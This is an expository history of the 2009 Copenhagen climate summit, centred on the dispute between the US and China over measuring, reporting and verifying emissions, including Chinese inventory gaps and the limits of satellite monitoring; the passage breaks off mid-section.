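# The 2009 Copenhagen climate summit and the US–China dispute over verification

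## Climate treaties before 2007, and what it means to measure, report and verify emissions

At the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, a United Nations conference held from 7 to 19 December, governments tried and largely failed to agree on limits to greenhouse gas emissions for the years after 2012. Close to 115 world leaders attended, according to the *Summary of the Copenhagen Climate Change Conference* (2009) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a specialist reporting service. The result was the Copenhagen Accord, a short political text of which the conference "took note", a UN formula for acknowledging a document without adopting it. In the best-known dispute of the last days, American negotiators wanted international checks on the emission cuts China had promised, and Chinese negotiators called such checks an infringement of their country's sovereignty. The underlying problem of how one power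 can confirm that a rival is keeping its word now arises again with possible limits on artificial intelligence (AI).

The United States and China both based their arguments on treaties that were already years old. Those treaties divided countries into two groups and required only one group to let outsiders examine its emissions figures.

### The convention and the Kyoto Protocol

Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) on 9 May 1992, and it came into force on 21 March 1994. It aims to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate. Nearly every state has joined, including the United States and China. The convention placed many duties on its members, but few were quantified and none carried a penalty (Congressional Research Service, *Status of the Copenhagen Climate Change Negotiations*,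 2009).

Annex I of the treaty lists the industrialised countries. It had 41 entries in 2006, according to the convention secretariat's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change Handbook* (2006). They were the countries that belonged to the OECD, the organisation of rich market economies, in 1992, together with Russia and other states of the former Soviet bloc. These Annex I parties promised policies aimed at bringing their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. The other 148 members were the non-Annex I parties, most of them developing countries, including China and India.

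The convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" holds that all states share the duty to protect the climate, but that those with more money, more technical capacity and a longer history of emissions should do more and act first. In the treaty's preamble (United Nations, 1992), governments noted that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions.

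Annex I lists countries by name. The treaty never defines a "developing country", so no threshold of income or emissions moves a state from one group to the other. This mattered little in 1992 but became important later. The Congressional Research Service reported that by 2009 non-Annex I parties produced most of the world's current emissions, although Annex I parties still accounted for most of the build-up since the Industrial Revolution. Each side in Copenhagen could cite one of these facts to support its position.

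Delegates agreed numerical targets in the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, at the third Conference of the Parties (COP), the yearly meeting of the convention's members. Annex I parties undertook to cut their combined emissions of six gases to an average of 5.2% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012, with a separate target for each country. Non-Annex I parties took on no targets. The protocol came into force on 16 February 2005, without the United States. President Clinton's government had signed it, but he never sent it to the Senate for approval. In 2001 President Bush announced that the country would not join, citing the uncertainty of the science, the possible cost, and the lack of commitments from non-Annex I countries.

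When the Kyoto Protocol took effect, it did not limit the two largest emitters, because the United States had not ratified it and China was not required to make cuts.

### Counting, declaring, checking

Diplomats refer to the whole business of establishing what a country emits as MRV, for measurement, reporting and verification. "Measurement" is a slightly misleading word. Nobody puts a meter on every chimney and exhaust pipe in a country. A government calculates its emissions, source by source, from two kinds of number:

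emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data describe how much of something people did in a year, such as tonnes of coal burned or head of cattle kept. The emission factor is the amount of gas emitted per unit of that activity. Suppose a power station burns a million tonnes of coal in a year, and that 55% of the coal's weight is carbon. Each tonne of carbon that burns completely becomes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, because it combines with oxygen. The factor is then roughly 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal, and the station emits about 2 million tonnes. The finished account, called an inventory, is the sum of many such products. To add up different gases, the compilers weight each one by its global warming potential, which is its heating effect over a hundred years compared with the same mass of carbon dioxide.

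Emissions are calculated by multiplying activity statistics, such as the amount of coal burned, by an emission factor, so errors in the two compound. If a statistics office misses a tenth of the coal, the emissions come out a tenth too low. If the factor is also a tenth too low, the result is 19% too low. Choosing the factor also involves judgement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, publishes default factors, but countries may use their own if these are more accurate and they explain openly how they got them. Checking an inventory therefore means checking the arithmetic, the evidence for the factors, and the activity statistics. The arithmetic is easy to redo, but usually only the country's own authorities hold the activity statistics.

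Article 12 of the treaty, reproduced in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, covers reporting. Every party must send the COP an inventory, "to the extent its capacities permit", and a general description of what it is doing to carry out the convention. Governments do this in a document called a national communication, which the secretariat must make public.

Verification is the step that caused the trouble, and the word covers very different things. Checks run roughly from weak to strong as follows:

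- Self-report: a government publishes its own figures, and nobody else examines them.
- Domestic audit: another authority of the same country checks the figures under that country's own rules.
- Discussion with foreign experts: outsiders read the report and put questions to its compilers, without passing judgement.
- Expert review: an international team examines the report against agreed rules and publishes its findings.
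- On-site inspection: foreign inspectors go to the plants themselves and take or verify readings, as inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites.
- Remote monitoring: others observe from outside the country, by satellite, air sampling or intelligence, and need no permission.

A discussion and a review can involve the same experts and documents, but a review ends in a published finding, which matters a great deal to a government that fears being found at fault in public. On-site inspection also means that inspectors no longer depend on what the government chose to write down. Remote monitoring comes last because the country being observed cannot refuse it, though it is not always the most informative method. Satellite images may show a smokestack clearly and still give a poor estimate of a country's yearly carbon dioxide emissions.

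### Who had to report what before 2007

Annex I parties were subject to expert review. Since 1996, they had been required to submit an emissions inventory to the secretariat by 15 April each year, covering every year from the base year (usually 1990) to two years before the filing. Each inventory consisted of standard data tables and a written report that explained methods and sources in enough detail for a reader to follow the assumptions. Governments also had to quantify the uncertainty of each estimate and recalculate earlier years if they changed their method.

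The secretariat first checked that each submission was complete, then compared the numbers and implied emission factors across countries to find outliers. Next, a team of experts in energy, industry, agriculture, forestry and waste reviewed each inventory and wrote a report on it. These individual reviews began as a voluntary trial with the 2000 inventories and covered every Annex I party from 2003. Most teams worked for five or six days at the secretariat in Germany, but some travelled to the countries under review. The COP asked for eight such visits a year, enough to reach each Annex I country about once every five years. In the 2005 round, experts reviewed 28 inventories centrally and nine in the countries concerned.

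These visits were audits of a calculation and fell well short of inspections. The review rules required teams to judge, "in a facilitative and open manner", whether the reported information was consistent with the guidelines. The reviews still involved information that governments guard. The COP adopted a code of practice for confidential information in 2003, and the reporting rules let countries merge categories to protect business and military secrets. Governments nominated the experts, who served in a personal capacity and had to pass an examination. Each team had two lead reviewers, one from an Annex I country and one from a non-Annex I country. An expert from a developing country therefore helped lead every review of an industrialised country, but developing countries did not undergo these reviews themselves.

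Reviews had greater consequences for countries with a Kyoto target. If an inventory departed from the agreed methods, reviewers could call for an "adjustment" to the figures. If the government disagreed, the enforcement branch of a compliance committee decided, so outsiders could overrule a state on its own emissions data. The United States had stayed out of the protocol, so reviewers examined its inventories under the convention but had no target to compare them with.

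Non-Annex I parties lived under a much lighter regime. They owed no yearly inventory, only one inside their national communication, and the timetable for that depended partly on money. UNFCCC's handbook gives the position in mid-2006:

| | Annex I parties | Non-Annex I parties |
|---|---|---|
| First national communication due | Six months after joining | Three years after joining, or after funding became available |
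| National communications filed | Three by most parties, a fourth by 22 | One by 132 parties, a second by three |
| Separate inventory | Every year | None |
| Years covered by the inventory | 1990 to two years before filing | 1994 or 1990 in the first report, 2000 in the next |
| Outside check | Expert review of inventories and communications | Secretariat collects and summarises; no in-depth review |

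There were reasons for treating the two groups differently. Compiling an inventory takes trained staff and decent statistics, many poor states emitted very little, and the convention obliged the wealthiest parties to pay the full agreed cost of developing countries' reports. Annex I parties, despite their stricter duties, did not always report on time. Their fourth national communications were due on 1 January 2006, and by May just over half had arrived. But the yearly reviews let outsiders track progress toward the 1990 goal. At the end of 2003 the COP could note that the combined emissions of Annex I parties in 2000 were below 1990 levels, mainly because emissions had fallen in the former communist economies. No comparable assessment was possible for the non-Annex I parties, whose inventories mostly covered a single year.

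A consultative group of experts did read developing countries' reports, and UNFCCC (2006) contains its analysis of 41 first communications submitted between May 2002 and April 2005. Its purpose was to identify technical problems that countries had in preparing their reports, so that others could help them improve, and it did not audit any country's emissions.

Governments already disagreed about how often developing countries should report. In 2002 the European Union proposed a report every three years, arguing that regular reporting would keep together the national teams that compiled the reports (UNFCCC, 2002). The COP adopted a looser rule in 2005. Developing countries were to "make all efforts" to submit their second and third communications within four years of receiving the first funding for them, and could take an extra year if needed.

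The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects in poorer countries, supported the preparation of China's first national communication. *China is second biggest greenhouse gas emitter*, a news report on the science site SciDev.Net, dates its release in Beijing to 9 November 2004 and describes it as the first time China had given details of its greenhouse gas emissions. *China's Second National Communication*, a project page of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), dates the same document to 10 December 2004. The earlier date is probably that of publication in Beijing and the later one that of formal submission to the UN. Both are more than ten years after the convention entered into force, but the deadline for the report could also run from the arrival of funds, so the lateness does not by itself show a breach.

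China published its first official emissions inventory in 2004, but the inventory covered 1994, as the guidelines allowed. *Current GHG Emissions in China* (2008), from the state-run magazine Beijing Review, gives the 1994 total as 4.06 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, including 3.07 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. It also gives a tentative estimate by Chinese experts of about 6.1 billion tonnes for 2004. By that estimate, the official total was only about two thirds of China's emissions in the year it was published. Almost all the growth came from carbon dioxide, which rose by two billion tonnes over the decade while methane stayed nearly flat.

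When negotiators began to argue about verification in 2007, they had only one full Chinese inventory, which was thirteen years out of date and which no international team had reviewed. China did not file its first biennial update report, a newer kind of report, until 12 January 2017, though it was due in December 2014. UNFCCC's *Technical analysis of the first biennial update report of China* (2018) presents the findings of a team of technical experts who examined it.

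### Decisions by consensus

Changing any of these duties required a decision by the COP, which has never agreed on how to vote. The convention required its members to adopt rules of procedure by consensus at their first session, but they could not agree on rule 42 of the draft, which was to set the majority needed for decisions of substance. As a stopgap they applied the rest of the draft, and every later conference has done the same. A simple majority can settle procedural questions, but decisions of substance need consensus, which in UN practice means that no state formally objects.

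A voting rule is hard to adopt because adopting it itself requires consensus, so any state that values its power to block decisions can block the rule too. On the opening day in Copenhagen, Papua New Guinea's delegate called agreement on "the lowest common denominator" gravely negligent and asked for decisions by a two-thirds majority. Eleven days later, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the conference heard that parties had kept to their "fundamental positions", and it continued without rule 42. The next day, objections from some developing countries were enough to stop the COP from adopting the Accord.

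## 2007 to November 2009: outside checking becomes an American condition and a Chinese objection

The Kyoto Protocol's targets covered only the years up to 2012. In December 2007 the COP met in Bali to decide how governments would negotiate what came next. UNFCCC's *Bali Action Plan* (2007) set up a working group that was to present its results in Copenhagen at the end of 2009. The group worked under the convention, so the United States and China both belonged to it. A separate group, without the United States, continued to discuss further Kyoto targets for industrialised countries.

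The plan replaced the earlier terms "Annex I" and "non-Annex I" with "developed" and "developing" countries. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–15 December 2007* (2007) recorded that many people considered this a breakthrough, because future duties might now depend on a country's economic capacity instead of a list from 1992. Some developing countries worried that industrialised countries would use the looser terms to escape their Kyoto duties.

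The drafters also applied the phrase "measurable, reportable and verifiable" to what governments would promise. From then on diplomats abbreviated it as MRV, and the American and Chinese delegations argued over what it applied to.

### The last day in Bali

A dispute over one sentence about developing countries kept the Bali conference going a day longer than planned. It was due to close at 6 p.m. on Friday 14 December, but a small group of ministers and officials argued over the text until after two the next morning. *Final hours of drama that led to the Bali decision*, by Jhamtani and Raman, two campaigners who watched the closing sessions, sets out the rival drafts side by side.

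Under the draft that most developing countries disliked, they were to take "measurable and reportable" actions, supported by technology and finance from abroad. The Group of 77 (G-77), a bloc of about 130 developing countries that negotiates together with China, offered almost the same wording but moved the requirement to the end of the sentence, after the technology and finance, and added "verifiable". The conference president's Saturday morning draft, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, also contained "verifiable" but still had all three terms at the front.

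China's delegates protested twice that the president had opened the full session while ministers were still negotiating the text in another room. Yvo de Boer, the head of the convention's secretariat, explained that his staff had not known of the other meeting, and left the hall in tears. After appeals from Indonesia's president and the UN secretary-general, India proposed moving the three words to the end.

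The European Union agreed, but the American delegate said that she could not accept the wording and asked for a better balance. People in the hall booed her. South Africa's delegate replied that developing countries had never before offered anything measurable, reportable and verifiable, and that the text already went beyond their duties under the convention. Papua New Guinea's delegate told the United States to lead or get out of the way. The American delegate then joined the consensus, after phone calls that reportedly involved Washington, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

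Observers disagreed from the start about the purpose of India's change. According to the Bulletin's analysis, India suspected that rich countries meant to relax their own commitments while asking more of poor ones, and wanted to hold the rich countries more firmly to the help they had promised. *Bali road map*, an article in the Indian news magazine Frontline, described the same proposal as an attempt to meet a long-standing American concern.

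At a less visible meeting during the same fortnight, the United States proposed that the consultative group of experts go beyond technical help and examine developing countries' national communications. Brazil's delegate opposed this on behalf of the G-77, which also refused, as it had at earlier meetings, to discuss the information in those reports at all. The meeting ended without agreement on a new mandate for the experts.

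### What the sentence required

The adopted clause covers "nationally appropriate mitigation actions" by developing countries, meaning steps to limit emissions that suit each country's circumstances. These actions are to be "enabled by technology, financing and capacity-building, in a measurable, reportable and verifiable manner". Capacity-building means training and help with institutions.

Grammatically, the last phrase can describe how developing countries act, how rich countries help them, or both. The choice makes a large difference to what each government had taken on:

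| What the phrase describes | What China would owe | What the United States would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries' actions | A count of its cuts, a report on them and a check of that report | No account of its aid |
| Rich countries' support | Nothing that others could check | An account of its money, technology and training, open to checking |
| Both | Checks on its actions | Checks on its support |

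However the clause was read, the United States also had to accept checks on its own emission cuts, because a neighbouring clause required the commitments of all developed countries to be measurable, reportable and verifiable.

A Chinese negotiator could read the clause even more narrowly. If "enabled by technology, financing and capacity-building" limits which actions are meant, the sentence covers only actions that receive help from abroad, which diplomats called supported actions. It would not cover unsupported actions, which a developing country paid for itself, so China could carry those out without having to report them to anyone.

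The Bali plan also left open who would do the verifying. In *Measurement, Reporting and Verification in a Post-2012 Climate Agreement*, Breidenich and Bodansky (2009) pointed out that the plan does not specifically mention international review. They noted that a country's own agencies or auditors can verify its actions, and that some fisheries treaties oblige each state to check its own fleet. So even a government that accepted verification could argue that its own auditors satisfied the clause.

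By late 2009 this first argument had mostly faded. According to the Congressional Research Service, most governments by then agreed that the three adjectives applied to developed countries' commitments, to developing countries' actions and to the support they received. One paragraph in a UNFCCC (2009) negotiating text listed the actions and the support and required "all of the above" to be measurable, reportable and verifiable. Governments still had to settle whether outsiders would check the actions that developing countries paid for themselves, and whether anyone would publish a judgement on them.

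### Why Washington made checking a condition

One American argument came from arms control. Hultman's *The Copenhagen Incarnation of Trust but Verify*, a commentary written at the summit for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compared the American position to the Cold War approach. Each country pays for its own emission cuts, while the whole world shares the benefit. A government that cannot tell whether others are cutting therefore has a reason to do less itself, so American negotiators wanted strong, internationally accepted monitoring rules.

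This was a demanding standard for an environmental treaty. Breidenich and Bodansky found that most such treaties have no procedure for verifying the figures governments report. Even under the Montreal Protocol, the successful agreement on gases that destroy the ozone layer, outsiders verify a country's data only after a complaint. Arms control treaties, by contrast, usually provide for inspections because cheating could bring a large advantage. The two authors thought verification matters most where an agreement is expensive to keep, which was true of a treaty to limit coal and oil use.

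The more immediate reason was Congress. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and the alternative, an ordinary agreement approved by law, needs a majority in both chambers. In July 1997, a few months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution 95 to 0. Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Under the resolution, the United States should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited the emissions of industrialised countries unless developing countries also took on specific, scheduled commitments in the same period.

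The resolution was not binding and contained nothing about verification. But any American negotiator expected to be judged by it at home, where a Chinese commitment that nobody outside China could confirm would be easy to attack. President Obama's team did not want another agreement that, like the Kyoto Protocol, had no chance in the Senate.

In June 2009 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill by Henry Waxman and Edward Markey to cap American greenhouse gas emissions, and senators were working on their own version. The Obama administration needed such a law to keep any promise it made abroad. During the summit the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, published an interview titled *President Obama's Chances of Success in Copenhagen* (Chandler and Smith, 2009). In it Smith, a former Treasury official who had worked on international negotiations, said that Congress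 had made international checks on China essential to any American legislation.

Opponents of the bill also argued that it would send jobs to China. A cap on emissions makes steel, cement and chemicals more expensive to produce, so factories may move to countries without such costs, and their emissions move with them. To address this, the House bill included a charge, starting in 2020, on carbon-intensive imports from countries that had not taken comparable action. China and India responded in Copenhagen with a proposal to forbid such tariffs. The tariff question made checking more important to both sides, because American officials would need some evidence about Chinese cuts before deciding whether to charge Chinese imports.

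American doubts about Chinese data had some basis. China had published only one emissions inventory, for 1994, and the Congressional Research Service said China had resisted rules that would make its reporting regular. *Teaming Up with the Dragon to Turn Down the Heat*, an article in the American magazine GOOD, described China's reluctance to "open up their books and defend them" as a long-standing obstacle in the talks.

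In October 2009, however, Chinese officials pledged to work with the International Energy Agency, a body of mostly rich energy-importing countries, on principles for more transparent data and on better Chinese energy statistics. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, welcomed the pledge and argued that such openness would be critical for reassuring American sceptics of the climate bill.

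The United States was almost $170 million behind in its payments to the GEF, the fund that helps developing countries prepare their reports, and Congress had refused to make a first payment of $400 million to a new clean technology fund at the World Bank. The Congressional Research Service thought that the arrears damaged American credibility in the talks on finance. The arrears also gave developing countries a concrete reason to insist that the Bali clause applied to support.

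### Why Beijing and Delhi refused

Hultman summarised the objections that Chinese and Indian officials had been making in public for months. They called international monitoring an infringement of sovereignty and an insult to their own regulators, whom they considered competent and answerable to their own citizens. Hultman added that either government could find outside checks hard to defend at home, because such checks recalled an unequal relationship that both countries wanted to leave in the past.

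In the nineteenth century foreign powers forced China to sign a series of treaties that took away its control over its tariffs and over the trial of many foreigners on its soil. For decades a British official ran its customs service. Britain ruled India until 1947. When Western governments demanded that foreign experts audit official figures, even a modest audit could remind people in both countries of this history.

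Smith described the Chinese refusal as a matter of principle. China believed that it was acting responsibly by committing to a target and that others should therefore trust it to report its own progress. She noted that the United States also relied on self-reporting under its Clean Air Act, although American companies had a thirty-year record of reliable reports and China had none of comparable length.

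Hultman and Smith were both American analysts, and neither quoted a Chinese official. Their accounts agree with each other and with the positions the Congressional Research Service recorded, but they are summaries and may omit some detail of Beijing's case.

China also based its position on who was paying and on the text of the 1992 climate convention, in which rich countries had promised to pay for developing countries' reports and to help with their climate policies. A foreign government that helped pay for a wind farm in China could reasonably ask how its money was spent, but Chinese officials argued that a wind farm China paid for itself was a domestic matter. China, India and Brazil also objected that the American and European proposals would erase the division between industrialised and developing countries that the convention was built on.

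American negotiators could reasonably answer part of the Chinese objection by noting that international experts already reviewed American inventories, so the United States was asking China to accept the same review. Chinese negotiators could reply that the convention deliberately placed this duty on Annex I parties. Which argument seems stronger depends largely on whether China in 2009 was more like the poor country it had been in 1992 or the largest industrial powers.

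India's delegation shared most of China's objections, although India emitted far less. It too was willing to announce a target as domestic policy but not to let foreigners check it. Indian negotiators had written the final version of the Bali clause, so they had a particular interest in its link between actions and support.

### Proposals for a middle course

Breidenich and Bodansky had suggested a compromise eight months before the summit, in a study for the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, an American policy institute. If a developing country paid for its own actions, its own authorities would verify them under guidelines agreed by the COP, and foreign experts would check only whether it had followed those guidelines. They saw a stronger case for international review of actions that rich countries paid for.

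The two authors also wanted regular emissions inventories from every major emitter. Developing countries' inventories could be less frequent and less rigorous than those of Annex I parties. Teams of experts would review several inventories at a time from one place, which would cost less than visiting each country. For actions without a national emissions target, they proposed a new report every two or three years, with agreed indicators for each type of policy. They said the fuel efficiency of cars, for example, would be easy to check compared with a vague promise to address transport emissions.

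By October 2009 the Pew Center (now C2ES) had gone somewhat further. Its paper *Verifying Mitigation Efforts in a New Climate Agreement* (2009) called for annual inventories from all major emitters and for national verification under international guidelines. Experts would then review the inventories and each country's report on how it had carried out and verified its promises. The proposal began with the domestic checking China preferred, then added the outside review the United States wanted. A government that rejected any foreign review of actions it had paid for would still have found the second stage unacceptable.

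The official proposal that the United States presented in Bangkok in the autumn went further. Every country except the least developed would report each year. Countries would write low-carbon strategies and list their actions in an international record. Independent experts would review the reports, and governments would then question one another about them in public sessions open to all parties. The United States offered to help fund this work in countries that could not afford it, and accepted that parts of the system would apply differently to poorer countries.

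That outline did not provide for foreign inspectors at Chinese power stations. Smith nevertheless described the Chinese as refusing "international inspectors", which made the American demand sound stronger than it was. The confusion is understandable, because a Chinese official could reasonably expect that reviews like those Annex I parties undergo would one day bring foreign experts to Beijing.

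### The moves of November 2009

At talks in Barcelona early in November, American delegates called on China to halve its emissions by 2050. China had already blocked discussion of any long-term global target, which would have implied a limit on the growth of its emissions. The two governments had more success with a vaguer text two weeks later.

President Obama visited China from 15 to 18 November and issued a joint statement with President Hu Jintao on the 17th. In the statement, reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Joint Statement* (2009), they agreed that the Copenhagen outcome should include emission targets for developed countries and nationally appropriate actions by developing ones. It should also "provide for full transparency" in carrying out measures to limit emissions and in providing finance, technology and training.

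The presidents thus chose the reading of the Bali clause under which both actions and support are open to view. But they wrote "transparency" where the Bali text has "verifiable", and they did not say who would check. A Chinese official could satisfy this wording by publishing a report, while an American official could maintain that transparency meant nothing unless others could question the report. In the same statement, the presidents called respect for each other's sovereignty a fundamental principle of the relationship.

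American commentators mostly read the passage as progress. NRDC, a large American environmental group, presented it in *Subtle but Important Shifts in Global Warming Positions Just Announced* as movement by both governments. The Center for American Progress saw China as increasingly willing to meet the standards of transparency and verification that a global agreement would need. The presidents' accompanying clean energy plans gave this reading some support because, as the Center noted, they included American help for China in compiling an accurate emissions inventory. Such help would improve the figures, but it did not commit China to letting others review them.

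On 25 November the White House offered to cut US emissions to about 17% below 2005 levels by 2020, the same reduction as in the House bill. The offer was provisional, and the final number would depend on the law Congress passed. Measured from 1990, the usual base year, the cut was only about 4%, because American emissions had grown by roughly 16% by 2005. The European Union had already written a 20% cut below 1990 levels into law and offered 30% if others made comparable efforts. China had called for developed countries to cut 40%.

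China announced its own target the next day. By 2020 it would reduce its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, by 40% to 45% from the 2005 level. This is a limit on a ratio, and total emissions can still rise:

emissions in 2020 ÷ emissions in 2005 = (1 − cut in intensity) × (output in 2020 ÷ output in 2005)

If the Chinese economy grew by 8% a year, slower than in the mid-2000s, output in 2020 would be about 3.2 times that of 2005. With a 40% cut in intensity, or emissions per unit of output, emissions would be 90% higher than in 2005, and with a 45% cut about 74% higher. They would stay at the 2005 level only if growth fell to around 4% a year or less. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the pledge could hold Chinese emissions at roughly their current level, which looks too optimistic unless growth had slowed sharply. Still, output would have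 grown much faster than emissions, and a country starting from a lower income had a reasonable case for an intensity target.

Because China's target was for emissions intensity, anyone checking it would need reliable figures for economic output as well as emissions. China called the target voluntary and domestic. Within days, India announced a similar goal of cutting its emissions intensity by 20% to 25% over the same period.

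On 28 November, in Beijing, representatives of Brazil, South Africa, India and China agreed to negotiate together in Copenhagen. People soon called the group BASIC, from the countries' initials. Jairam Ramesh, India's environment minister, gave reporters a list of four things the group would not accept:

- legally binding emission cuts for its members
- obligations to limit emissions without support from abroad
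- international checks on actions that they paid for themselves
- the use of climate policy as a barrier to trade

He added that the four would walk out together if rich countries tried to force these terms on them. China's objection to outside checks was now the declared position of four large developing countries. This made it harder for China to concede the point alone, and the United States could no longer treat it as a bilateral matter.

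The group's members did not have identical interests. Brazil had offered to bring its emissions 36% to 39% below their projected level in 2020, mostly by slowing deforestation. South Africa planned for its emissions to peak by 2025 and had attached conditions to its target. Outside the group, Uganda, speaking for the least developed countries, had said that all countries would need to act. The G-77 had long resisted dividing developing countries into smaller categories, because it feared that the larger ones would then have to accept targets. The larger countries had now formed such a category themselves, BASIC, to avoid having to accept targets.

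### The gap on the eve of the summit

Smith observed that the major countries had mostly decided on their commitments before they arrived in Copenhagen, and that monitoring and money were among the questions still open. Neither the American nor the Chinese government proposed renegotiating the other's 2020 target as a condition for a deal.

The United States and China agreed that China would report more than it had before and that rich countries' support should also be transparent. China and India had less reason to object to outside scrutiny of actions with foreign funding, and most proposals provided for it. Washington and Beijing disagreed about outside scrutiny of the actions China paid for itself, which by China's account included its entire carbon-intensity target.

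The United States wanted annual reports on those actions, an entry in an international record, a review by independent experts and public questions from other governments. China was prepared to set the target in its own law and plans, have its own authorities check the results, and publish them. On the scale from self-report to remote monitoring, a discussion with foreign experts fell between China's domestic audit and the American expert review.

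The American side of the exchange was also incomplete. When the conference opened on 7 December, the United States had not formally submitted its emissions target or named a sum for aid to developing countries, so Chinese negotiators who wanted to measure and verify American support did not yet have a figure to start from.

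## What outsiders could check about Chinese emissions in 2009

China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide, but its government published no yearly estimate of its emissions, according to *Inventory of China's Energy-Related CO2 Emissions in 2008*, a study for the US Department of Energy. Foreign reviewers and Chinese auditors would therefore have had no official figure for recent years to examine. The government did publish detailed energy statistics, and anyone could multiply those by emission factors to get a total, as several foreign organisations did.

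### Two official totals for one country

The National Bureau of Statistics designs China's energy surveys. Provincial offices collect the returns from firms and households, check them and send them to Beijing. The bureau then publishes an energy balance for the country and one for each of 30 provinces, and the provincial figures should add up to the national figure.

Emissions calculated from China's provincial energy tables did not match those calculated from its national ones. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, compared the two for every year from 1997 to 2010. The provincial total was 10% above the national one in 2003, 5% above in 2004 and 18% above in 2010, when the totals were 9.08 and 7.69 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The 2010 gap was larger than Japan's yearly emissions. Coal accounted for 71% of the gap.

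The bureau attributed the gap between provincial and national figures to different factors used to convert each fuel into a common unit of energy. Guan's team tested this by comparing tonnes of raw coal, which need no conversion, and found that the provinces still reported 24% more than the national table for 2010.

The team offered two other explanations. First, small firms produced 31% of China's coal in 2009, and many kept no records. Some mines that the government had ordered to close had reopened or moved. In the provinces' own figures for 2009, coal consumption exceeded supply by 522 million tonnes, or 17%. Second, superiors judged local officials by economic growth, so those officials overstated output and then reported enough energy use to match it. Beijing's energy-efficiency target pushed the national coal figure down, though Guan and colleagues thought this was unintentional.

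In 2006 the bureau revised its energy data, raising its original figures for 2000 by 23%. Austria's yearly revisions, by comparison, stayed within 2–3%. Both figures come from the National Research Council's *Verifying Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2010), in which a committee of American scientists studied how well a country's emissions can be checked. The revision supports both sides of the dispute, because Chinese data had been badly wrong for years but Chinese statisticians had corrected them without any foreign review.

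### Foreign estimates from Chinese books

The United Nations, the International Energy Agency, the US Department of Energy and the oil company BP all publish energy figures for China. All four rely mainly on what the Chinese government reports, so agreement among their figures is weak evidence that they are accurate. The National Research Council concluded that no truly independent data on fuel use existed for any country. An outsider could redo the arithmetic and spot inconsistencies, but could not find coal that was missing from the official statistics.

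Foreign estimates also differed. In 2007 a Dutch government agency estimated that China had emitted more than the United States in 2006. Gregg Marland of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, called the comparison "a toss up" in Scitizen's interview *The Growth Rate in Chinese Emissions Has Been Incredible* (2007), but thought the United States had still been ahead. A year later Gregg, Andres and Marland (2008), in *China*, estimated that China had overtaken the United States in late 2006. Chinese emissions had more than doubled in five years, so even a large error in the estimates shifted the date by only about a year.

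In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *CO2 emissions booming, shifting east, researchers report*, Marland put the uncertainty at about 5% for the United States and possibly 20% for China. The National Research Council's committee used 15–20% for China. It took that range from the paper by Gregg and colleagues, and Marland sat on the committee, so the two figures are best read as one informed judgement rather than two independent estimates.

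### Measuring from the air and from orbit

A government that did not trust Chinese statistics could in principle use measurements of the air instead. Stations around the world record carbon dioxide levels, and scientists use a computer model of the winds to work backwards from those readings to where the gas entered or left the atmosphere, a method called tracer-transport inversion.

In 2009, atmospheric measurements were close to useless for estimating one country's fossil fuel emissions. Air crossing a large country picks up very little extra carbon dioxide. The committee estimated the average rise at 0.76 parts per million for the United States and 0.06 for Australia. Plants and soils take up and release far larger amounts, which vary with the season and the weather. Measuring stations were also so scarce that adding or removing one could change the estimate for half a continent from a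 net source of carbon dioxide to a net absorber.

Satellites were not yet accurate enough to check emissions either. The best in orbit was Japan's GOSAT. The committee considered a 500-megawatt coal plant that emits about 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In a light wind, the plant would raise the average concentration within the area of one GOSAT reading by about 0.4 parts per million, but GOSAT's error was 4 parts per million. An American satellite, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory, was designed to take readings over a much smaller area, where the same plant would add about 1.7 parts per million. That was roughly equal to its design error of 1 to 2 parts per million, so detection was at least plausible. Its launch failed in February 2009. Even in orbit, it would have covered only 7–12% of the land surface over a planned life of two years.

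The committee expressed its error estimates as bands at about 95% confidence. The ranges reflect differences between countries:

| Quantity | Method | Error in 2010 | Error possible after 3–5 years of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil-fuel carbon dioxide, developed countries | National inventory | Under 10% to 25% | Under 10% |
| Fossil-fuel carbon dioxide, any country | Air measurements and models | 50% to over 100% | Under 10% to 50% for one year, under 10% to 25% for a ten-year change |
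| Cities and power plants | Air measurements and models | Over 100% | 10–25% for one year, under 10% for a ten-year change |
| Change in forest area | Satellite images | 10–100% | Under 10% to 25% |
| Methane, developed countries | National inventory | 10–50% | Under 10% to 50% |

The American intelligence agencies paid for this study, but the committee used only public data because it thought a treaty needs evidence that everyone can see. Classified satellites may have given Washington more information, though an agency that already had a good method would have had less reason to commission the study.

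Remote monitoring had produced one success in China. Burning fuel releases nitrogen dioxide as well as carbon dioxide, and satellites can track nitrogen dioxide well over industrial regions. Researchers had used these measurements to find problems in China's official energy data before the 2006 revision. They could show that something was wrong with the trend, but could not convert the measurements into tonnes of carbon dioxide because the ratio between the two gases differs from one furnace to the next.

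### What an error in growth does to the pledge

If China's economy grew by 8% a year from 2005 to 2020, its output would grow to 3.17 times its 2005 level, and the promised 40% cut in carbon intensity would let emissions grow to 1.90 times theirs. Suppose the official statistics for 2020 report exactly those numbers.

Now suppose that the emissions figure is right but the economy really grew by 7% a year. Output multiplied by only 2.76, and the true cut is

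1 − (1.90 ÷ 2.76) = 31%

Emissions are the same in both cases, but nine of the promised 40 points have gone, more than a fifth of the pledge. Larger errors do more damage:

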